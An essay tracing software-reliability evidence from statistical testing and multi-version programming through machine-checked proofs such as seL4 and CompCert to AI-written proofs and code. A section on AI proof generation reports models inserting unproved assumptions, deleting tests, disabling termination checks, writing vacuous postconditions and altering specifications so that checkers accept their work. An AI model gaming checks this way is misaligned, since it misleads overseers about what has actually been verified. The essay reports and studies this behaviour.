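An often-quoted requirement for civil airliners allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out that a system that only just met this requirement would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many such systems, so they did not think the requirement was unreasonable. It formally excluded software faults, but they saw no reason to exempt software when everything else had to meet a numerical requirement.

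Testing for this requirement with one copy of the software would take about 340,000 years. Unlike the 30,000 years Dijkstra calculated for trying every multiplication, this testing would not end in certainty.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center looked for ways around the problem. If software is allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, testers running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years for the first failure. These systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

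Running tests faster than real time helps if the software rarely receives input. A program that receives one input an hour, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, could reach the same target in about 32 years. But flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, a rate testers can't change, so at a tenth of a second per test they would save no time.

Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which use the record of failures and repairs to predict how reliable a program will become. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six repairs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the 23rd would take more than 300,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

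Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in the tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent failures show up first, so each later repair tends to remove a rarer fault and improve the program less. A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the one it removes, so testers need a new failure-free run after each repair to rule that out.

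### An even chance of lasting as long again

The 3/n rule gives a limit on the failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini asked a more direct question, which was how likely the program is to keep working. Suppose an observer begins with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that the program runs for another t hours without one is

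t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 91% chance of lasting another 100 hours, a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and about one chance in a million of lasting another billion. It must already have run for a billion hours without failing to have an even chance of lasting another billion.

An observer with other evidence of a program's reliability can start from a more favourable belief. But Littlewood and Strigini showed that if people want an even chance that the program will run for a million hours without failing, and are willing to test it for only a thousand, they have to be almost as confident before the tests as after them. The tests add very little, so whether the final confidence is justified depends almost entirely on whether the earlier belief was.

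A good record with similar projects is one possible justification. If a development method has produced n reliable enough programs in n attempts, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next program will also be reliable enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11 in 12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target. That is far too high for software that controls an airliner. The calculation also assumes that the new project is like the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity.

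The guidelines for certifying airliner software set no numerical limit on software errors, because no available method gave trustworthy figures. They called for good practice and documentation instead, which Littlewood and Strigini thought fell far short of the assurance needed. Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors were never to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands (occasions when the software has to act). By the 3/n rule, testers can support that figure with 30,000 failure-free demands, which take three weeks at one a minute. Any further safety the plant needs has to come from other equipment.

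### Faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years

In 1984 Edward Adams of IBM published data that show why the last faults are so hard to find. He had traced failure reports for nine of the company's most widely used products over several years. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, summarise his results by how often a typical user would see each fault cause a failure:

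| Average time between failures from one such fault | Share of repaired faults | Share of failures users would see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The pattern was nearly the same in all nine products. About a third of the faults were in the group that caused failures least often, the kind Hoare later used in his calculation for a mature system.

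People came across such rare faults only because the products ran on so many machines. Suppose a program has 1,000 faults, and each causes a failure once every 5,000 years on any one machine. One machine then fails 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.2 times a year, or once every five years, and its owner will probably think the program is excellent. If 10,000 machines run it, they have 2,000 failures a year between them, and the supplier hears of five or six a day.

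If the supplier had tested the program on ten machines for a year before release, it would have expected two failures. Repairing both faults would have left 998 faults and reduced customers' failures from 2,000 a year to 1,996. The repairs might also have made things worse. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that in most cases an earlier attempt to fix something else had caused the failure.

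Cobb and Mills used these figures to argue for the random, usage-based tests of the Cleanroom method. The two rarest groups account for 61.6% of the repairs but only 2.9% of the failures. Testers who try every path equally will therefore spend most of their effort on faults that hardly any user will encounter. Cobb and Mills calculated that usage-based tests are 21 times as efficient at extending the average time between failures. The argument is good if all failures are about equally serious, but much weaker if a rare one could crash an aircraft.

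Widespread use can eventually provide the billions of hours of operation that testers can't. Cobb and Mills mention the 63,000 lines of software in IBM's Wheelwriter typewriter, which millions of people had used over more than six years without reporting a software failure. If a million of these typewriters each ran for 500 hours a year over six years, they ran for 3 billion hours in total, just enough for the last row of the first table. This evidence depends on typists noticing and reporting failures. Although it's acceptable for a typewriter, people also had to rely on the software for years before the evidence existed.

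### Twenty-seven versions of one program

If engineers can't show that one program is reliable enough, they can have several teams write versions of it separately and use the majority answer. With three versions, the system gives a wrong answer only when at least two fail on the same input. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, and the system handles one input a second, the chance of a system failure in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, it could be as high as about 1 in 100.

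Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions fail independently. They ran their tests in 1984, before the Eastport Study Group asked for research on this question, and also used a missile defence program. It reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen conditions and determines whether to launch an interceptor.

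Students wrote 27 versions, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. They worked alone from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of an older program that had been through several million tests.

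Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently, their individual failure rates would predict about 126 inputs with joint failures, a tenth of the number observed.

About half of the faults involved two or more versions. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact mathematics but can give a different answer when the computer rounds the numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways this can happen. One of their programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

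Littlewood and Strigini explain that separately written versions of a program can fail together just because some inputs are harder than others, even if the programmers make different mistakes. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and every version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each version then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, a given pair would fail together on 1 input in a million. But the pair fails together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or 1 in 10,000, although neither programmer influenced the other.

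The strongest criticism came from Algirdas Avižienis, a leading advocate of the technique, and three of his former students. They objected that the programmers were students with no prescribed method, that the programs were small and poorly tested, and that their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after first presenting the experiment.

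They pointed out that their versions had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. One UCLA study was said to contradict theirs, but they could find no evidence that it had tested for independence. Its researchers had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led team, which included one of the critics, had since run 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs. It used a method close to the one the critics recommended and also found that failures were not independent.

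I think the reply settles the narrow question of whether engineers may assume independence. It leaves open how large the effect would be in other software. The versions had between 327 and 1,004 lines, and nobody had repeated the experiment with professional teams, though Knight and Leveson noted that their most experienced real-time programmer had made several of the same mistakes as others.

Voting still reduced the average failure rate, from about 700 per million inputs for single versions to about 40 per million for groups of three. If the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed about once per million inputs. An engineer who multiplied the separate failure rates would therefore have overestimated the improvement by a factor of about 40.

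Testing can't remove this uncertainty at the level of reliability that airliners need. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million. A hundred years of tests would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

Interest in N-version programming has recently revived because AI systems can write extra versions of a program cheaply, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports. But these versions may not be independent, and the same is true of AI safeguards that back each other up.

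### One complex channel and one simple one

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, by Littlewood and John Rushby (2012), considers a different kind of pair, in which two separate programs, called channels, do the same safety job. Channel A is an ordinary complex program that presumably contains faults, so its makers claim only that it seldom fails. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be "perfect". Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* defines perfect software as software that will never fail in operation.

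Suppose either channel can shut down a nuclear reactor without the other. Let p be the probability that A fails on a demand, and let q be the probability that B is not perfect. Then

probability that both fail on a demand ≤ p × q

To see why, suppose 100 reactors have B channels developed in the same way, and one of those channels is imperfect. In the other 99 reactors, B always works, so A's failures do no harm. In the worst case, the imperfect B fails every time A does, so that reactor's pair fails as often as A alone. Averaged over the 100 reactors, the pair therefore fails at most one-hundredth as often as A.

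This multiplication would be wrong if q were the proportion of demands on which B fails, because B might fail on exactly the demands that A fails on, as Knight and Leveson's versions tended to do. But whether B is perfect was settled when its programmers finished it, and doesn't vary from one demand to the next.

If A fails on 1 demand in 10,000 and B has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the pair fails on at most 1 demand in a million. Engineers would need 3 million failure-free demands to support that figure by testing the pair as a black box. They can support the figure for A with 30,000, and the remaining factor of 100 comes from studying B.

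Simplicity therefore gives us a justified probability that the program will never fail, which tests alone can't provide. Tests can only show that failures are rare, and showing that they are ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests. If the largest-of-four program passes a million random tests, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in a million. The argument about the running maximum covers every input, so the only doubt is whether it and its assumptions are right. If we are 99% sure that they are, the program has at least a 99% chance of running for a billion hours without failing, whereas 1,000 failure-free hours could justify only a one-in-a-million chance.

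Simplicity matters because people have to be able to check the argument. At one fault per thousand lines, a 20-line channel B has a 2% chance of containing a fault, but a 1,000-line channel has a 63% chance. If we treat any fault as an imperfection, adding the short channel lowers the upper limit on the system's failure rate to a fiftieth of A's rate, while adding the long one lowers it only to 63% of A's rate. Careful analysis would lower both probabilities, but it is much easier for 20 lines.

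The formula applies only if the system has a safe state that either channel can bring about alone. A reactor can shut down and railway signals can turn red, but an aircraft in the air can't stop. B also needs its own sensors and hardware, or at least ones that don't fail together with A's.

Perfection also requires more than meeting a specification, because the specification may be wrong. Rushby measures it against the safety claims for the whole system. A channel that correctly returned the largest of four temperatures would not be perfect if a broken thermometer could make it miss a dangerous temperature. So q has to include the chance that the engineers misunderstood the reactor.

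That chance can also undermine the multiplication. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues return to the problem that an assessor's doubts about A and B may be connected. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the engineers misunderstood the reactor. If they did, A fails on 1% of demands and B is certainly imperfect. If they didn't, neither channel ever fails. Taken separately, the figures are still 1 in 10,000 for A and 1 in 100 for B, but in the worst case the pair fails on 1 demand in 10,000, no better than A alone.

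Someone also has to justify the value of q. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating record of similar earlier systems. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule, bringing q down to 1% would take 98 comparable channels, all known to be perfect, and few engineers have that many. The alternative is to rely on the analysis of B itself. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that the set of such problems was "now empty".

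## 2009 to 2026: Machine-checked proofs of programs

In 2009, sixteen years after Littlewood and Strigini gave that verdict on proof, a team in Australia finished a proof of an operating-system kernel with thousands of lines of code. The proof used the same kind of reasoning as the argument about the running maximum, but a machine checked every step.

### Adding up a list

The following program adds up a list of n integers, in positions 0 to n − 1:

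```
total := 0
i := 0
while i < n do
    total := total + list[i]
    i := i + 1
return total
```

To prove that a program sums a list correctly, one first writes its specification in exact notation. Let S(k) be the sum of the first k elements, so that S(0) = 0 and S(k + 1) = S(k) + list[k]. The specification has a precondition, which must be true before the program starts (the list has n elements), and a postcondition, which must be true when it ends (the program returns S(n)).

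The loop can run any number of times, so a checker can't go through it round by round. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true from round to round, like the one about the running maximum. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, also require it to imply the postcondition when the loop ends. Here the invariant is

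total = S(i) and 0 ≤ i ≤ n

The proof then comes down to four statements, which must be true for every list:

1. At the start, total and i are both 0, and S(0) = 0.
2. If total = S(i) and i < n before a round, then the new total is S(i) + list[i] = S(i + 1), and i + 1 is at most n.
3. When the loop ends, i is not less than n. Since i is also at most n, it equals n, so total = S(n).
4. The loop does end, because n − i falls by 1 in each round and can't go below 0.

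Dafny, a programming language with a built-in checker, passes such statements to an automatic solver. In an interactive system such as Isabelle, people guide the proof and the machine checks it.

If the programmer mistakenly writes "while i <= n", statement 2 is false when i = n, because i + 1 exceeds n, and list[n] does not exist. The checker also rejects the correct program if the programmer leaves "i ≤ n" out of the invariant, because the invariant then doesn't rule out i > n at the end. A rejection can therefore mean that the program is wrong or only that the proof is incomplete.

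If the checker accepts a program, the proof covers every list, provided its assumptions hold. Three elements of a billion each add up to 3 billion, which is too large for a 32-bit Java integer. A checker that treats integers as unlimited will accept the program, even though it returns −1,294,967,296 for this list in Java. Bentley's proof of binary search went wrong in the same way. If the checker uses 32-bit integers, the proof fails until somebody adds a precondition that keeps the sums small enough. Everything a proof relies on is called its trusted base, which usually includes the specification, the checker, the compiler and the hardware.

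### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a small kernel that leaves jobs such as controlling devices to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe how they proved that the kernel meets its specification. It had 8,700 lines in the language C and 600 in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions.

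The team described the kernel at three levels of detail. For example, when the kernel chooses which task to run next, the specification allows it to pick any ready task, or none. In the more detailed design, the kernel searches lists of tasks from the highest priority to the lowest. The C code does the same search and includes the details of how the lists are stored. The team proved that the design allows everything the C code can do, and that the specification allows everything the design allows. The proof makes no assumption about the other programs on the machine, which may be faulty or malicious.

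The proof has 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts it at about 3,500 printed pages. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis objected in 1979 that nobody would read such a proof, but a machine checks this one, so people don't need to read it. Isabelle can also export its proofs in a form that a small, separate program can check.

Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. About nine of those 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that other projects could use. Klein and colleagues expected the proof of a similar kernel to take six.

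Tests and student projects had found 16 faults in the C code before the team began to verify it in earnest. The proof work revealed another 144, bringing the total to about 18 per thousand lines, although the programmers had worked from a very precise design. Many of the faults were typing errors or misreadings of the design. In one place, the code checked for zero to see whether any device needed attention, but the hardware used 255 to mean "none". Many of these simple mistakes could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

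seL4 was therefore far from right at its first run. The proof allowed the team to find its faults without waiting for them to cause failures. It also exposed mistakes in the documents that the programmers had worked from. Heiser (2009), a member of the team, counted about 150 in the design and about 150 in the specification.

The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of tests and use, nobody has found a place where the verified code departs from its specification. That code is now about 10,000 lines long. At one fault per thousand lines, a program of that length would almost certainly contain several faults. The project is reporting on its own kernel, but the proof very likely made a difference.

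Over the same period, the project found small faults in every class of code and assumption that the proof did not cover, including the start-up code. In 2009 the team had not proved the 1,200 lines of start-up code or the 600 lines of assembly language. At one fault per thousand lines, 1,800 lines have a 17% chance of containing no faults.

The team made the proof feasible by restricting what it had to prove, as Dijkstra had recommended. The kernel ran on one processor and handled interruptions from devices only at a few chosen points, so few other activities could change its state halfway through an operation. The programmers also avoided several features of C, including the goto statement. The restrictions slowed the kernel only slightly. Sending a message took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 in a similar kernel that used a hand-written assembly routine, though the team had not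 yet proved its own fast routine correct. In the 1970s, a team at UCLA had simplified a kernel so that it could be verified, which made it about ten times slower.

### What size and change cost

The seL4 proof has more than 150 invariants, compared with one for the list program. One of them is that when a record in a chain points to the next record, the next points back. The team had to show that the operations on these chains preserve this property and that no other kernel operation destroys it. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the larger of the proof's two stages.

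This suggests one reason the effort of a proof might grow faster than the length of the program. A program with 20 operations and 20 invariants has 400 combinations to check. If a program twice as long has twice as many of each, it has 1,600. Many of these checks are trivial, because the operation doesn't touch the data the invariant is about. More of them are trivial when the designers have separated the components well.

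Suppose it takes six person-years to verify 8,700 lines of code. Verifying a million lines would take about 700 person-years if the effort grew in proportion to length, and about 79,000 if it grew with the square of the length. For comparison, the estimate at Garmisch for the whole of OS/360 was 5,000 person-years or more. We can't tell from one kernel which forecast is closer.

Garman had asked researchers for reliable ways to modify programs. Klein and colleagues recorded what several changes to seL4 cost:

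| Change | Size of the change | Work to repair the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations that users can't observe | small | roughly in proportion to the change |
| A new operation that runs a fixed series of existing ones | one day to design and write | less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and separate address spaces | several person-months to design and write | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
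| Single-use permissions to reply to a message | less than 5% of the code | about one person-year |

The second row supports Maurer's claim that most of the old proofs still hold after a change to one component. In the last row, a small change took 17% of the original proof effort. The earlier proofs had relied on the kernel creating and deleting permissions only under carefully controlled conditions. The change added a feature that did both during ordinary messages, and some statements the team needed turned out to be false. This effort would be very hard to predict from the number of lines.

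The claim that proving seL4 correct was far cheaper than conventional certification at a high level of security is weak, because the estimates of the certification cost are rules of thumb that differ tenfold. Klein and colleagues put it at $10,000 a line, or $87 million for seL4, while Trustworthy Systems gives $1,000 a line, or $8.7 million. The lower estimate is not much more than the $6 million that Heiser gave as the cost of the proof project.

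### A compiler with a proof

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler would translate the C code correctly. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) shows that a compiler can mistranslate even a short, correct function. The function stores 1 in x and 255 in y, then returns whether x is greater than y. One widely distributed version of the GCC compiler translated it into machine code that returned true.

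Researchers found compiler faults with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs, each with a single correct result under the rules of the language. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. A compiler that disagreed with the others was probably at fault. In three years the researchers reported more than 325 faults to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

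Knight and Leveson had found that separately written programs often fail together, so the majority might have been wrong. But Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suggest this is because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways, and most of the faults are in the parts that work on those representations. Failures may therefore be more independent in some kinds of software than in others, so engineers have to measure this each time.

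One of the 11 compilers was CompCert, which comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the program. Csmith found six faults that made CompCert produce wrong code without warning. All six were in a part the proof did not cover, the front end, which first reads the C program. The main developer then extended the proof to more of the front end.

Another fault was in the specification. CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The compiler could therefore produce an instruction containing −44,432, although the real processor has room only for numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. The proof did not rule this out because it relied on the faulty description. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the instruction, so the error did no harm.

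The middle end of a compiler rearranges programs to make them faster. Csmith found faults there that produced wrong code in every other compiler it tested, but found none in CompCert, even after about six years of processor time. This is a rare direct comparison between software with a proof and software without one, though it is limited because Csmith did not generate programs that used text strings, recursion or numbers with fractions.

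The seL4 project later found another way to guard against compiler faults. For some versions of the kernel, it proved that the compiled machine code does what the C code says, so a compiler fault can't introduce an error into them unnoticed. The project still has to trust the hardware.

### Where verified systems still fail

A distributed system consists of programs on several computers that have to cooperate over a network, even when messages arrive late or machines break down. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues read and tested the code of three such systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 faults, many with serious effects such as crashing servers.

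In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, José Miguel Faria (2017) quotes the researchers' account of where these faults were. Some were in the specifications, and others were in the tools used to check or build the systems or in the "shim layer", the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the operating system. The researchers found none in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, although they spent more than eight months looking there. Protocols are especially hard to design correctly, so the proofs had dealt with the part where designers most needed help.

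MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, points out that a specification may require too little, for example by omitting that a request must take effect at most once. Suppose a customer's computer asks a bank to transfer £10, receives no answer and asks again. Under such a specification, a bank program that transfers £20 is correct.

Fonseca and colleagues also compared the proved protocols with known faults in unproved distributed systems, and found a sharp contrast. Jones (2017), replying under the same title, objected that this was the wrong comparison, because a proof takes a great deal of expert work and the same work might have removed as many faults through testing or inspection. Settling this would require giving similar teams the same budget and different methods. The seL4 figures don't settle it, because the 16 faults found by testing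 and use took much less effort to find than the 144 found by proof.

### Proofs written by AI systems

If proofs are expensive mainly because they require expert labour, AI systems that write proofs could make more of them affordable. Their mistakes matter less here than in most of their work, because the checker rejects a wrong proof and the system can try again.

Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, took 849 tasks from eight systems written in the language Rust, including operating systems and storage software. Experts had already specified these systems and proved them with a checker called Verus. Each task was to prove one function, with the experts' proofs removed. The model could run the checker as often as it liked. The results with ordinary coding tools were:

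| Model | Released | Tasks proved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 17% | $0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 64% | $6.70 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50% | $1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 81% | $5.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 94% | $13.70 |

The models were probably not repeating proofs from their training data. Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the tasks from one of the systems, which was unpublished when the experiments began. Models also completed 33 proofs that the experts had not yet finished in an operating-system project.

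By Dijkstra's formula, if each function has a 94% chance of success, a hundred functions would all succeed about once in 500 attempts. In ordinary programming, nobody would know which ones were wrong. Here the checker identifies the six or so failures, and people can work on those or ask the model to try again. The formula still gives the chance of finishing at the first attempt, but an unfinished proof is much less dangerous than a hidden fault.

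People had already done some of the hardest work in these tasks by designing the systems, specifying them and dividing them into functions. For about half of the tasks, they had also supplied lemmas, intermediate results that help with the main proof. When Yang and colleagues removed the lemmas, Opus 4.5's success rate on those tasks fell from 92% to 87%. Its success rate on the hardest of the eight projects was only 41%, at $96 per task. Specifications in that project averaged about 2,000 lines per task, four times the overall average. A model that can prove most of a system's functions correct one at a time might not be able to design, specify and prove the whole system.

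Other studies had lower success rates. Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, tested language models on 303 C functions. VeriFast checks programs that link records together in memory, and it needs many annotations. In one example, 16 lines of code need 34 lines of annotation. The researchers tried ten models on a sample, then ran the best three on all the functions. Only 31.4% of the results passed the checker. In 50 failures they examined closely, 94% of the errors came from gaps in the models' knowledge of this kind of checker, including its syntax, and few came from faulty logic.

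Feedback probably explains part of the difference from VeruSAGE-Bench. Fan and colleagues recorded what the model wrote in response to a prompt, while the VeruSAGE models could use the checker's error messages. Faria and colleagues measured the effect of feedback on 110 small programs in Dafny, using Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 together. The models' first answers passed for 51% of the programs. Five separate attempts raised this to 57%, but up to eight rounds of repair using the checker's messages raised it to 98%.

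Feedback does not always lead to the proof that people wanted. In *TrustedCode* (Danial and Khan, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 tried to translate ten short Python functions into a language that a checker could handle, with up to ten attempts at each. It succeeded with nine and failed with a simple sorting program. Adding up a list took all ten attempts, and the model finally replaced the loop with a function that adds one element to the sum of the rest. That is nearly the definition of S(k), so the proof no longer needs a loop invariant. The new function adds up a list correctly, but its proof doesn't show that the original loop was right.

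### Programs that pass because they promise little

A model that keeps trying until the checker accepts its work may also succeed by proving less than the task requires. The most direct way is to insert a statement that the checker accepts without proof. Faria and colleagues had to stop models from doing this, and from deleting tests or switching off the check that a program ends. Yang and colleagues used a separate program to check that the models had not altered the task.

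A weak specification is harder to detect. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but the postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 passes, even if the list is 5, 3, 7. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) uses this example to explain why "verified" can mean very little. The student's magic square of zeros had the same problem, but a model can produce thousands of such programs without anybody reading them.

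They tested an existing method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and then converts it to Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they generated 1,640 solutions to simple programming problems. The checker accepted 99.1% of them, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, the checker had established only properties such as that the program ends and doesn't use a nonexistent list position. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to the separately defined specification.

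The 1.9% figure makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The researchers' test checks only for a reference to the specification, so it rejects a program whose postcondition states the whole requirement directly. The method also gave the model an example without a postcondition, which it probably imitated. Most of the programs also worked, with 92.6% of all the solutions passing the ordinary tests. Still, someone told that 99.1% were "verified" would be badly misled about what had been proved.

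Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that requires every postcondition to refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its fully verified programs failed tests that the model had not seen. Some of these failures may come from the translation into Rust or from mistakes in the tests, but weak specifications probably caused others.

Tests can also check the specification itself. Faria and colleagues wrote tests that the checker must prove from the postcondition alone. For the list program, one such test could be that the sum of 1, 2 and 3 is 6. If the postcondition requires only that the result be at least 0, the checker can't prove this, and the test fails. But a postcondition that requires the right sum only for lists of three elements would pass. A handful of tests can't rule out such errors, so somebody has to read the specification.

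A model may change even a good specification. In the VeriFast study, the models changed the intended behaviour in 8% of preconditions and postconditions. If nobody compares the new version with the original, the checker will verify the program against the wrong specification.

### How much there is left to read

The largest-of-four program has a specification of two short conditions, while seL4's has 4,900 lines. That is about a third of the length of seL4's C code, which takes 15,000 lines in the same notation. In 1979 Turner expected specifications to be about as long as the programs they describe. He was too pessimistic about seL4, but 4,900 lines are still far more than anyone can keep in mind at once.

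People make mistakes in specifications too. Heiser counted about 150 in seL4's specification, or roughly 30 per thousand lines. The team found many of them because the proof couldn't be completed while the specification and the design disagreed. But a proof can still succeed if the same misunderstanding affects both in the same way. If such mistakes remained at a rate of only one per thousand lines, the chance that the specification's 4,900 lines contained none would be less than 1%.

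One remedy is to prove that the specification guarantees a property that people care about and that is shorter to state. The seL4 project proved that its specification prevents one program from altering another's data without permission. A reader who wants only that guarantee can check its statement and the rules for setting up the system, instead of all 4,900 lines of the specification. CompCert has a similar advantage because its users want something easy to state, which is that the translated program behaves as the original specifies. The hard part is defining the two languages correctly, as the PowerPC mistake showed.

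Proof can therefore close the part of the gap between short and long programs that comes from mistakes in turning a specification into code. So far there is good evidence of this for programs of around 10,000 lines, and AI systems may make it practical for longer ones. The rest of the gap comes from the specification, and is small when a short statement captures what people want, as with sorting or isolating programs from each other. A payroll system's specification must include every rule about overtime and court orders, and a proof checker can't detect a missing one.

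## 2021 to 2026: Programs written by AI systems

Dijkstra and Mills attributed the trouble with large programs partly to human limits. People forget things, get tired and work from outdated documents. A language model, the kind of AI system that now writes much software, can take in thousands of lines at once and does not get bored. If human weaknesses were the only reason large programs are harder to get right than short ones, the difference should disappear when a machine writes the code.

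### From single functions to whole projects

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and a few tests check whether the model's version works. OpenAI's model, Codex, could not run its code before the tests did, so each program had to be right the first time it ran. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had a hundred attempts and only one had to be right.

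For an experiment on size in the same paper, the researchers wrote 13 simple building blocks, such as converting text to lower case or removing every third character, and asked Codex for functions that applied several of them in turn. Each extra block divided the success rate by two or three, which is Dijkstra's P = p^N with p at a half or less. Even if each block only halves the rate, five extra blocks reduce it to 1/32 of the original.

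Chen and colleagues remarked that a human programmer who can chain two blocks should be able to chain any number. That is nearly true, because the blocks don't interact and a person can check each one separately. But a person chaining a thousand blocks would also make a mistake somewhere, so people may differ from the model only in having a higher probability p of getting each block right.

By mid-2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 90% of the problems in the HumanEval benchmark, but the benchmark's tests were too weak to catch many faults. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) used about 80 times as many tests, and many programs that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. They also found faults in 18 of the benchmark's 164 human-written reference solutions.

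SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests models on whole projects. Its 2,294 problems come from the records of 12 Python projects. The model receives the project and a report of a fault or a missing feature, and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. The best model they tried, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems. In the same year, GPT-4 solved 67% of the problems in HumanEval.

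Scores have since risen greatly. In April 2026 Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems that people had checked. But the meaning of "first attempt" has changed. Current systems can search the project, run the code and fix their mistakes before they submit anything, so the first submission may come after dozens of runs.

The checked problems also had defects. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the 500, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, so a model that failed only those would score 84%. OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, so scores in the nineties may partly reflect memorization. Most of the problems need only a small change to a program that people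 designed, which is much easier than writing the whole program.

### Longer files, longer programs

In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Ministral3-14B and Qwen3-Coder-30B one try at each of 212 real changes to eight projects written in C. The models received a description of the change and the file it belonged in, and could not run anything. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other two are small enough to run on a laptop, so all three are far weaker than the best models of 2026.

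The changes were small, with a median of 4 lines for repairs and 15 for new features. GPT-4o got 69 of the 212 right, or 33%. Its success rate ranged from 13% to 60% across projects, and each of the other two models got none right in at least one project.

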